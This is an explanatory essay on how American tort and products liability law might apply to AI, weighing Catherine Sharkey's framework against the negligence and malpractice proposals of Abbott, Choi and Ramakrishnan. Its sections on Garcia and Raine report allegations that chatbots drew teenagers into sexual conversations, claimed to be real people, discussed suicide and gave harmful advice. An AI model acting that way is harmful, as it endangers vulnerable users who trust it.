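# Catherine Sharkey's products liability framework for AI and its rivals

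## How American law assigns responsibility for accidents, and where AI stands

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that people harmed by AI should be able to sue its makers under products liability, the law on harm from defective products. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott, Bryan Choi and Ketan Ramakrishnan make different proposals, but each would have courts judge conduct instead, either by the ordinary rule of reasonable care or by the customs of a profession.

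All four argue about tort law, the part of American law under which an injured person can claim money from whoever is responsible for the injury. State judges built most of it case by case, and it applies to a new technology from the first day, whether or not a legislature has acted. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan called the regulation of foundation models (AI models trained on broad data that people can put to many uses) "anemic" and expected tort law to provide most of the governance until that changes.

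### The liability rules

Suppose a hospital pump delivers ten times the intended dose of a painkiller into a patient's vein, and she suffers brain damage. Whether anyone has to pay her depends on which rule the court applies.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient must show that somebody owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and injured her as a result. If the hospital skipped the pump's yearly service, jurors decide whether a reasonably careful hospital would have done the same. If everyone involved took reasonable care, she gets nothing, however bad the injury.

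Professional malpractice is a form of negligence in which the profession, in effect, sets the standard of care. If a doctor is sued for choosing the wrong dose, jurors hear expert witnesses on what doctors customarily do, rather than simply applying their own idea of reasonable care. A doctor who followed the custom will usually win.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Even if the pump's manufacturer inspected every unit with the best equipment available, it must still pay if the pump was defective. The patient doesn't have to find out who in the factory made a mistake.

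Products liability law governs claims against manufacturers, distributors and retailers over defective products. The rule changes with the kind of defect, so the term doesn't mean strict liability, though people often use it that way.

A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one item depart from its intended design, such as a cracked valve in a pump that left the factory that way. A design defect is a danger in the design itself. For example, every pump of a given model might have a keypad on which a tired nurse can enter 50 instead of 5.0, and no upper limit on the dose. Failure to warn means not telling users about a risk that isn't obvious, such as the pump running fast when its battery is low.

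Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, and Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the courts' reasons for this. The manufacturer is best placed to test its goods and track their failures. It can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers, through insurance or a slightly higher price. And the patient would have great trouble proving what went wrong on an assembly line she has never seen. Judges found these reasons weaker for design defects, for which they use two main tests.

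Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is strict because it does not consider how careful the manufacturer was. Under the risk-utility test, jurors ask whether the risks of a design outweigh its benefits. Some courts also require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer one that the manufacturer could feasibly have used.

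The risk-utility test is much closer to negligence than its place in products liability suggests. Suppose a dose limit would add $5 to the cost of each of 100,000 pumps and would prevent four injuries costing $1 million apiece. The manufacturer saved $500,000 by omitting the limit and caused $4 million of harm, so the design fails the test. In a negligence case, jurors would weigh the same two sums to decide whether a reasonable manufacturer would have fitted the limit. Sharkey calls the test "negligence-inflected". Products liability still lets the patient challenge the pump's design without showing which engineer made a bad decision, and she may be able to recover from a distributor that did nothing careless. But the standard for her design claim is often close to negligence, and most courts judge warnings by reasonableness too.

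These categories can be applied to software, though the fit is imperfect. John Villasenor, in Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, imagines an AI system that reads MRI scans. If the maker doesn't disclose that the system is unreliable on low-resolution images, the claim is failure to warn. If the system learns from use and gets better at spotting some abnormalities but worse at spotting others, a patient could allege a design defect. If the maker promised that the system would learn from radiologists' corrections but accidentally left that feature out, there might be a manufacturing defect. But copies of a program rarely differ the way two pumps can, so manufacturing defect, the category with the firmest strict liability rule, may seldom apply.

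### How the rules developed

In the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only the party who had sold her the product, a restriction called privity. A car owner could sue the dealer but not the manufacturer. New York's highest court removed the restriction in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), after a wheel collapsed on a car that Buick had sold through a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a carelessly built car endangers life and limb, and that rules from the days of the stagecoach did not suit cars. An injured person still had to prove negligence, but she could now sue a manufacturer that had not sold her the product directly.

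In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the California Supreme Court upheld, on negligence grounds, an award to a waitress who was hurt when a bottle exploded in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wrote separately that the manufacturer should be liable even without negligence. He argued that mass production had replaced handicraft and hidden manufacturing from the public, often behind trade secrets.

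Two decades later his view had become orthodox. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow though they aren't bound to. Section 402A of its second Restatement of torts (1965) adopted strict liability for products more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most product suits at the time were about manufacturing defects, such as the one in the exploding bottle. As suits over designs and warnings multiplied, courts turned to the risk-utility test. The Institute's Third Restatement (1998) kept strict liability for manufacturing defects and required a plaintiff in a design case to identify a reasonable alternative design. By Sharkey's account, most courts have not adopted that last requirement, but a majority use some form of risk-utility test.

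This history makes Sharkey confident that courts can reshape the rules for AI, as they did for the automobile and again for mass-produced goods. She is right that courts have adapted, but when products became complicated, they moved back towards negligence.

### Product, service or information

Products liability applies only if there is a product. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, whose distribution and use are similar enough. Software is hard to classify. A chatbot resembles a service because it runs on the company's computers and answers requests. Courts judge services by reasonable care because they have never wanted to impose strict liability on doctors or accountants. A chatbot's answers also consist of words, and courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products.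 But the company supplies the same program to millions of people, much as a manufacturer does with a toaster. The Third Restatement suggests a partial answer by treating mass-marketed software as a good and custom-written software as a service.

The best-known case on whether information is a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which people fell severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked using a published guide. A federal appeals court rejected their products liability claims, reasoning that the physical book was a product but the ideas in it were not. Earlier cases had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them because a pilot uses a chart directly, like a tool.

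For years, courts mostly kept software out of products liability. Berbari and Laws, in *From Code to Courtroom*, cite federal rulings that a video game, Amazon's website and the Airbnb app were not products. Statutes in Tennessee and Ohio define a product as something tangible, which gives judges there less freedom to count software as one.

More recently, judges have asked which part of the software caused the harm instead of considering the software as a whole. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a driver for the ride-hailing company hit a pedestrian, who alleged that the app had forced the driver to look at a screen. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than any idea it conveyed. In *Doe v. Lyft* (2024), Lyft had approved a driver whose photograph did not match the one on his licence, and he and an accomplice assaulted a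 passenger. A federal court in Kansas reasoned similarly and let the passenger's claim proceed because it concerned the system for verifying drivers.

Social media has divided courts more sharply, even within California. In 2023 a federal court there, hearing suits over harm to young users, examined the platforms' features one by one, including age verification, screen-time limits, barriers to deleting an account and algorithms. It concluded that several of these resembled tangible goods closely enough to count as products. A California state court hearing similar allegations refused to apply products liability. It reasoned that users share no common expectation of safety because each sees something different, and that products liability presupposes a "static thing". Sharkey thinks both courts relied too heavily on tangibility and should look to mass production and the scale of possible harm.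 The state suits still went ahead under negligence. By September 2026 the two sides were arguing over evidence for another round of bellwether trials, which test representative cases before a jury, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a federal trial court. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters. He grew deeply attached to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are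 true. The ruling of 21 May 2025 therefore decided which claims could go forward, not whether the app was defective.

Garcia's complaint concerned both the app's content and its design. The content included sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide. As for the design, she alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, that it gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and that the company had programmed the characters with human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. It held that the app is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions within it.

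That line is easy to apply to a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what any character says. It is harder to apply to the characters' mannerisms. The complaint describes characters that stutter, write "Uhm" and insist they are real people, and they do all of this in words. The line is harder still to apply if a plaintiff claims the company trained the underlying model badly, because that claim is about what the model tends to write. The court did not have to resolve this to let the suit continue.

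The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. The court allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output is speech. It kept Google in the case as a possible component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. It also let the negligence claim proceed, reasoning that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Because the negligence and products liability claims both survived on the same facts, *Garcia* gives no reason to prefer products liability to negligence.

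The court declined in July 2025 to certify the ruling for an early appeal (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, later reported an agreement "in principle" to settle Garcia's suit and others. The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case ended before a jury weighed the evidence or an appeals court reviewed the ruling's reasoning, which other judges are free to follow or ignore.

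### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son Adam. In the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, their lawyers allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its risks. They bring both claims under strict liability and again under negligence, so the case could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the strict liability claim for defective design invokes the consumer expectations test. But the lawyers also allege that the risks of ChatGPT's design outweigh its benefits, so that claim also involves the kind of weighing used in negligence.

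OpenAI answered that Adam Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Misuse is a familiar defence in product cases, but it is limited because manufacturers must make their products safe for reasonably foreseeable uses. Much may therefore depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen that a teenager in distress would use ChatGPT as Raine did.

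In February 2026 the Superior Court of California in San Francisco grouped twelve such cases, including *Raine*, under common management as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen by late July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight separate suits against OpenAI by state attorneys general and five more by private plaintiffs in one week of October.

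Federal courts have cases too. In April 2026 a judge in San Francisco refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The judge doubted that a parallel state case over the mother's death would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI has asked a court to throw out a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Neither step decides whether ChatGPT is a product.

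Congress could decide by statute whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products, whether standalone or part of something larger. According to Berbari and Laws, it would give individuals, groups of plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General four years to sue in federal court. The bill lapses unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. The European Union has already passed a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product subject to no-fault liability however the supplier delivers it. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

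## Sharkey's argument that lawsuits bring risks to light

When a technology is new, regulators often know too little about its dangers to write good rules. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that lawsuits can supply the missing knowledge. She quotes Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. He said that large language models have "got to be regulated" and that the leading companies wanted regulation, but that even they had no good suggestions for how to do it.

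If a regulator acts on so little knowledge, it may stifle something useful, but waiting leaves people exposed. Tort law starts from an injury that has already happened, so it needs no forecast. The injured person sues, and the threat of such suits gives companies a reason to learn about the danger and disclose what they know. Sharkey calls this effect information-forcing. Companies and courts also try out precautions and remedies, and the regulator can turn the ones that work into general rules. Those rules then displace some of the lawsuits, so she describes the process as a feedback loop.

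Sharkey's historical example is hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas. At first nobody knew how much it threatened groundwater or health, and hasty rules might have entrenched bad practices. She cites the law professor Thomas Merrill, who contrasts Europe, which didn't frack because of these worries, with the United States, which went ahead and found that many of the feared harms didn't occur. The comparison supports trying a technology before regulating it, but it doesn't show that regulators learned anything from lawsuits, and Sharkey doesn't trace any fracking rule back to a suit.

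Prescription drugs fit her argument better. A manufacturer must run three phases of trials before the FDA will let it sell a drug, but the people in the trials are fewer and less varied than the patients who will take it. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000. A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss this, but among a million patients there will be about 50 cases. Sharkey wants the manufacturer either to take such evidence to the FDA, which can require a new warning, or to face lawsuits. In her Lawfare article of the same year, she quotes the Supreme Court's statement that "State tort suits uncover unknown drug hazards". The Court also observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers know more about the drugs than the agency does. This account is plausible, but the Court didn't measure how often lawsuits uncover such hazards.

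### AI that changes after release

Some critics think AI needs an entirely new legal regime because it can keep learning once people are using it. Sharkey replies that the law already copes with products whose risks emerge in use, such as drugs. The analogy is imperfect because a pill sold today is chemically the same as the pill in the trial, whereas an updated model may behave differently from the one its developer tested.

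Her better answer relies on the duties that manufacturers already owe after a sale. The Third Restatement requires a seller to warn of a substantial risk that it discovers, or reasonably should discover, once the product is in use. Courts have also required makers of drugs and medical devices to carry out reasonable tests. Sharkey concludes that an AI developer can't test its model for dangers before release and then ignore what happens afterward.

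Users raise a different difficulty, because their prompts help to determine what a chatbot produces. To address it, Sharkey turns to *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold equipment such as turbines and pumps without asbestos, other companies' asbestos parts were added later, and people exposed to the asbestos sued the equipment manufacturers for failure to warn. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the plaintiffs. The majority reasoned that the equipment manufacturer will often be better placed than the parts maker to warn about the combined product. The dissenters thought that the parts maker understands the dangers of its asbestos part best.

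Sharkey is interested in the two sides' shared aim of finding the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The idea comes from the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi. A court could ask whether a chatbot's developer or its user is that party without working out how the model arrived at a particular answer. In Sharkey's example, a company learns that people are retraining its image generator on child sexual abuse material. Like the turbine manufacturer, the company might then have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards.

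*DeVries* doesn't go quite that far. The Court decided it under maritime law and limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, and an image generator doesn't require abusive images to work. Sharkey can still borrow the reasoning, but the justices disagreed on the answer even though they agreed on the question, so a developer can't be sure in advance which harms a court will expect it to prevent.

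### Medical devices and the FDA

AI medical devices are already subject to both regulation and lawsuits. By Sharkey's account, the FDA had authorised 692 of them by October 2023. The agency regulates medical software as a device, and therefore as a product. An early one, approved in 1995, helped laboratory staff recheck cervical smears. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic device, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease.

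The FDA at first approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change with use. In 2023 it proposed letting a manufacturer describe its planned changes and have them authorised along with the device. Sharkey would go further and move much of the agency's effort from review before sale to monitoring afterwards.

How a device reached the market also determines whether an injured patient can sue. A high-risk device normally needs full premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to submit evidence that the device is safe and effective. Under the lighter 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to figures Sharkey published in 2009, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 hours on a 510(k) review.

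In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device bars most products liability claims over it. This is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including tort claims. A jury that found the design unsafe would contradict a judgement the FDA had already made. A 510(k) clearance involves no comparable judgement about safety, so claims over devices cleared this way can go ahead.

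Sharkey would refine this with her "agency reference" model. Courts would find out which risks the FDA had considered, and a claim would proceed only if it raised evidence of a risk the agency had not considered. For example, the FDA might approve an AI system for spotting strokes on brain scans, knowing that it misses 4% of them. A patient who argued that 4% is too many would lose, because the agency had already weighed that risk. But a patient with new evidence that the system misses 20% on images from older scanners could sue. This gives the manufacturer a reason to report evidence of risks to the FDA promptly, because evidence the agency has considered can no longer support a suit.

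That is the most exact form of information-forcing in the essay because it directly rewards disclosure. But Sharkey also expects full approval to preempt claims over high-risk AI devices, which is hard to reconcile with her test. If a fully approved device turns out to have a danger that the FDA never considered, the patient should be able to sue by her reasoning. The model also needs an agency with a record that the court can consult. For general-purpose chatbots, there is no counterpart to the FDA that could review a developer's evidence and shield the developer from suits in return.

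### Liability insurers

Sharkey also includes insurers in the loop. An insurer sees claims against many companies, so it can notice patterns that no single client would. Because it pays for accidents, it has reason to share what it knows when it understands how to reduce a risk better than a client does. Sharkey and the insurance scholar Kenneth Abraham call this "coaching" and expect more of it as the threat of liability grows.

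There are early signs of such a market. The company behind IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance and has agreed to cover doctors who use the device. Sharkey finds it curious that the policy covers malpractice rather than products liability, but she infers that developers of medical AI expect to be sued. She is less sure that insurers will widely offer separate AI policies. Insurance against cyberattacks took years to develop because companies bought little of it until courts began to hold them responsible for security breaches. Insurers may also share what they learn only with their clients, which would not help a regulator much.

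### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan doubts that the threat of a suit makes companies look for risks. Suppose a developer wonders whether its chatbot reinforces delusions in people with psychosis. If it runs a study and the answer is yes, lawyers for an injured user can cite the study as evidence that the chatbot causes harm and that the developer knew. Evidence that the developer knew can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. If the developer never runs the study, the lawyers have to find their own evidence. The developer could cite the study as proof of reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan thinks that benefit may not outweigh the legal risk of running it.

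He thinks both lawsuits and bad publicity discourage research. In other industries, regulators push companies to do research, and American agencies can demand tests or reports on chemicals, cars and consumer goods. He sees no comparable pressure on AI developers, so he expects the problem to be worse for AI.

The way a company releases a model can also affect how much evidence exists. If a criminal uses an AI model in a cyberattack and the developer runs that model on its own servers, the developer's logs may record what the criminal did. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anybody can run a private copy, and the victims will often be unable to prove which model the attacker used. A company may therefore be less likely to be held liable for the more dangerous kind of release.

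Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule provides a partial counterweight, because a jury might find the open release itself careless, but that a strict liability rule provides none. It is unclear whether products liability provides one, because it is unsettled whether a jury applying the risk-utility test could treat the manner of release as part of a product's design.

Ramakrishnan grants that negligence doesn't solve the problem. Under negligence, internal documents about what a company knew can decide whether it is liable at all, so the company has good reason not to create them. He considers extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose the harm they cause, but he doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants legislation that requires developers to investigate risks and gives independent parties the power to check that they do.

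Sharkey also expects the best system to combine regulation with lawsuits, and she warns against waiting too long. The FDA was slow to regulate genetic tests sold directly to consumers, and meanwhile 23andMe built a large private database of genetic information. The two scholars disagree about the period before regulation arrives. She relies on lawsuits to produce knowledge during that time, while he fears they will suppress it. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa reviewed Sharkey's essay for Jotwell in 2025. She called the proposal a useful stopgap but worried that developers would "break things and pay damages later".

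### What suits have revealed

The best evidence for the whole loop comes from the car industry. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers' investigations directly helped start recalls. Reynolds also argued that the risk-utility test encourages these investigations, because the injured person usually has to hire an engineer to examine the design. This is a problem for anyone who wants both strict liability and more information, because lawyers need to uncover less when plaintiffs have less to prove. Sharkey's argument from information therefore works best for the parts of products liability that most resemble negligence.

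Litigation over social media shows how much a lawsuit can reveal. In discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, Meta produced records of a 2020 study code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it shut the research down because of these findings. Meta says it ended the research because the study's methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. The company had opposed unsealing internal documents, Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

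A trial can make such material public. In early 2026, jurors in Los Angeles saw documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described their efforts to attract and keep young users. The jurors found Meta and Google negligent (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026) and awarded the plaintiff $6 million (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Because the verdict was for negligence, the case shows that a suit can bring out internal documents without anyone first deciding that an app is a product.

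Documents from the same company also support Ramakrishnan's fear. In October 2025 the D.C. Superior Court, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, ordered Meta to hand over four documents in which researchers recounted advice from its lawyers. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, after the federal social media litigation had begun. Two relay advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those findings. Another describes the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk.

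Legal advice is normally confidential. Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to obscure its liability, so she removed the protection. She did not decide whether Meta had done so, and the company replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

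Other judges have been less willing to open Meta's legal files. In January 2026, a federal judge declined to lift confidentiality on similar grounds (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). A federal magistrate judge did the same in June over messages in which lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). But in July the District's highest court refused to overturn Williams's order, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had supported Meta's challenge. In August a federal judge refused to let Meta broadly block a former researcher from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work (Daily Journal, *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*, 2026).

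The dates suggest how both scholars could be right. Meta carried out Project Mercury before the federal litigation started, and discovery later revealed the results. After the litigation began, Meta's lawyers tried to limit what researchers wrote down. Suits may expose the research a company has already done while discouraging it from doing more. This evidence comes from one company, though, and some of the lawyers' advice concerned government investigators rather than private plaintiffs. A regulator that depends on companies' voluntary research could face the same problem.

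The suits against AI companies are newer and have produced mostly allegations. The Raines' first complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could release GPT-4o a day before a rival Google model, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that GPT-4o passed. Ramakrishnan takes complaints like this as a sign that plaintiffs will look for evidence of misconduct even when the law doesn't require it, since juries tend to award more against a company that behaved badly. But the Raines made these allegations before discovery, so they can't show what a court can force OpenAI to reveal.

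Government action has followed some of the private suits. In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Sharkey's loop predicts government action like this, but the order of events doesn't establish that the private suits prompted Texas to sue.

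### What settlements conceal

Most of what discovery uncovers stays private unless someone files it in court or uses it at trial, and a settlement can keep it private. Fracking, Sharkey's own example, illustrates the problem. Bloomberg News reviewed hundreds of legal and regulatory filings and found that drillers from Wyoming to Pennsylvania had paid people who blamed them for ruined water, usually on condition of silence. It concluded that these agreements kept data from regulators and health researchers (*Fracking Companies Silence Water Complaints With Sealed Settlements*, Insurance Journal, 2013).

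In one case a settlement kept a witness from testifying to a regulator. Laura Amos believed that gas drilling near her Colorado home had caused her tumour. Encana, which owned the well, disagreed but bought her property for $310,000 in 2006, and she signed a non-disclosure agreement. Years later Colorado's oil and gas commission subpoenaed her to testify about a proposed rule on water tests. A lawyer for conservation groups asked the commission to withdraw the subpoena, saying Encana's attorney had told him the company would sue her if she talked.

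A secret settlement doesn't prove that the claim was true. An industry spokesman told Bloomberg that companies often settle meritless claims because a trial would cost more. Open records can also help a defendant. When a Pennsylvania judge unsealed one family's $750,000 settlement, the driller Range Resources said the file supported its claim that drilling had caused no health effects. Settlements don't have to be secret, either. Southwestern Energy insisted on an open settlement in Arkansas to avoid suspicion, and Pennsylvania families who settled with Chesapeake for $1.6 million refused to keep quiet, according to Earthjustice's *Chesapeake Settles $1.6 Million Pollution Case*.

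Much of the public evidence on fracking came from government instead. Pennsylvania's regulators linked oil and gas drilling to about 120 cases of water contamination between 2009 and 2012, according to documents that Insurance Journal describes. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency concluded from its own study that fracking can affect drinking water in some circumstances (APM Reports, 2016). Sharkey's example therefore supports her argument less than she suggests, at least where the parties can settle in secret. Garcia's suit against Character Technologies also settled before jurors could see internal documents like the ones from Meta that the Los Angeles jury saw.

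## The case for judging conduct: Abbott, Choi and Ramakrishnan

A pedestrian hit by a human taxi driver has to prove negligence. If a self-driving taxi hits her, she can sue the manufacturer under products liability, which may be strict. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, argues that this difference makes machines more expensive to use than people, even when the machines are safer, and so delays automation that would save lives.

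### Abbott's reasonable computer

Under Abbott's remedy, the manufacturer must first prove that its machine is safer, on average, than a person doing the same task. Jurors then treat the accident as if a person had caused it, comparing what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done. They don't examine how the company designed the machine. The company is liable if the machine's conduct falls short of the reasonable person's.

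Abbott illustrates this with cranes. If a human operator misjudges the spot and drops a steel frame on a passer-by, the operator is liable for negligence. If a crane tips over in normal use, the manufacturer is strictly liable. Now suppose a computer operates the crane and drops the frame in the wrong place. Abbott says the law treats this accident like the tipping crane. He thinks it has more in common with the operator's mistake, because the computer has taken over a person's job.

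Abbott argues mainly from arithmetic. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer would cut the total only to 101, whereas replacing the human with a second ordinary computer would cut it to 20. Abbott would therefore accept a weaker incentive to improve machines in return for faster adoption. The trade is worthwhile only if a gentler liability rule persuades people to switch.

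In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) adds that a test based on what the machine did would be simpler to administer than one based on its design. That is plausible for the second stage, since jurors know what careful driving looks like. But much of the difficulty moves to the first stage, where the lawyers must argue about averages. In one of his examples, Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles, and the victims' lawyers show that the true figure is one per 50 million. Abbott would then return the company to strict liability.

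Abbott would eventually hold people to the machine's standard. Suppose a woman driving at 40 miles an hour hits a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead. Today she might not be liable, if no reasonable driver could have stopped in time. Under Abbott's rule she would be liable if a self-driving car would have stopped in 100 feet. He makes exceptions for people who couldn't get or afford such a machine, and for cases with an overriding reason not to automate, such as a regulation that requires a human operator. Everyone else could still drive, but at their own financial risk.

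This sounds harsh, but courts already hold a driver with slow reflexes to the standard of an ordinary driver, even if he did his best. Abbott's rule would likewise hold nearly all human drivers to a standard above their ability. The rising standard would apply to machines too, so a court could compare a self-driving Audi with a self-driving Volvo.

### One accident under two tests

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cause one serious injury per million miles and a self-driving car causes one per ten million. A company runs 100,000 of these cars, and each covers 10,000 miles a year. They cause about 100 serious injuries a year, where human drivers would have caused 1,000. One of the cars hits a cyclist who swerves from behind a parked van. A better sensor would have detected her in time. It would cost $20 a year per car, or $2 million for the fleet. It would prevent ten such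 injuries a year, and since each injury costs $500,000, it would save $5 million.

Under Abbott's test, the company first proves that its cars are safer than human drivers. Jurors then decide whether a reasonable driver would have avoided the cyclist. If nobody could have reacted in time, she gets nothing, however cheap the sensor was. Under the risk-utility test, jurors compare $2 million with $5 million and find the design defective. The car's advantage over human drivers doesn't help the company, because the jurors are comparing the car with a better version of the same car.

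Abbott's test can be harsher on a company than the risk-utility test. Suppose a careful driver would have avoided the cyclist, but the sensor costs $100 a year per car, or $10 million in total. The company loses under Abbott's test because its car drove worse than a person would have. It may well win under the risk-utility test, because the sensor would cost more than the injuries it prevents.

Sharkey replies that Abbott overlooks how products liability encourages care. A manufacturer could be liable for omitting a reasonable alternative design, such as the sensor, that slightly reduces risk across many cars. It could also be liable if consumers came to expect self-driving cars to be safer than any human driver. She also thinks Abbott contrasts products liability and negligence too sharply, because the main test for design defects already resembles negligence.

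Sharkey's reply works well against the first version of Abbott's test, which gives the company no reason to fit the sensor if even a careful human would have hit the cyclist. His later standard would partly fix this problem, because the cyclist could point to a rival's car that has the sensor, but it would help the cyclist less if no rival had fitted one.

### Whether liability slows innovation

Abbott's proposal depends on the belief that liability keeps safer machines off the market. He cites a 2004 study in which, by his account, the economist Amy Finkelstein explains that a federal compensation fund encouraged vaccine development by protecting manufacturers from liability. This suggests that liability can deter innovation, but shielding a company from liability is a much larger change than moving it from strict liability to negligence. People injured by vaccines could also claim from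 the fund, whereas Abbott's test may leave the cyclist without compensation.

Abbott's own account of the car industry gives some reason to doubt that the legal change he wants is needed. At least 44 corporations, including Apple, Google and General Motors, had already invested billions of dollars in self-driving technology without it. Abbott accepts that tort law is only one influence on automation and that consumer demand would bring automation about anyway. He also lists other ways to speed it up, such as research grants and vouchers for people who trade in conventional cars. These would not take away an injured person's claim.

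### Choi's three conditions for a profession

Choi asks who should decide what counts as careful work. Malpractice law defers so heavily to a profession's customs that a doctor may follow a minority school of thought most colleagues reject.

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that courts should give an occupation this protection if its practitioners rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, if bad outcomes are unavoidable even when the work is competent, and if society needs the service despite those outcomes. Prestige and licences don't matter, he argues, because courts first applied the rule to doctors when medicine was divided and held in low regard. The rule exists because jurors may too easily blame a doctor for a death that no doctor could have prevented.

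AI developers partly meet the condition about judgement. They choose a model's structure, its training data and its hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) largely by trial and error. But they often reuse choices that worked before, and much of the work on data is routine, so Choi sees less room for judgement than in ordinary software development. They meet the condition about bad outcomes more clearly, because a model only approximates the world and some errors are inevitable. For example, a medical system trained in a well-equipped hospital may fail in a poorer one.

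Choi doubted that AI met the last condition. In 2024 he thought it was only beginning to enter common use, and that losing it would not cause the acute hardship that losing doctors or lawyers would. Leading AI researchers were asking for development to slow down.

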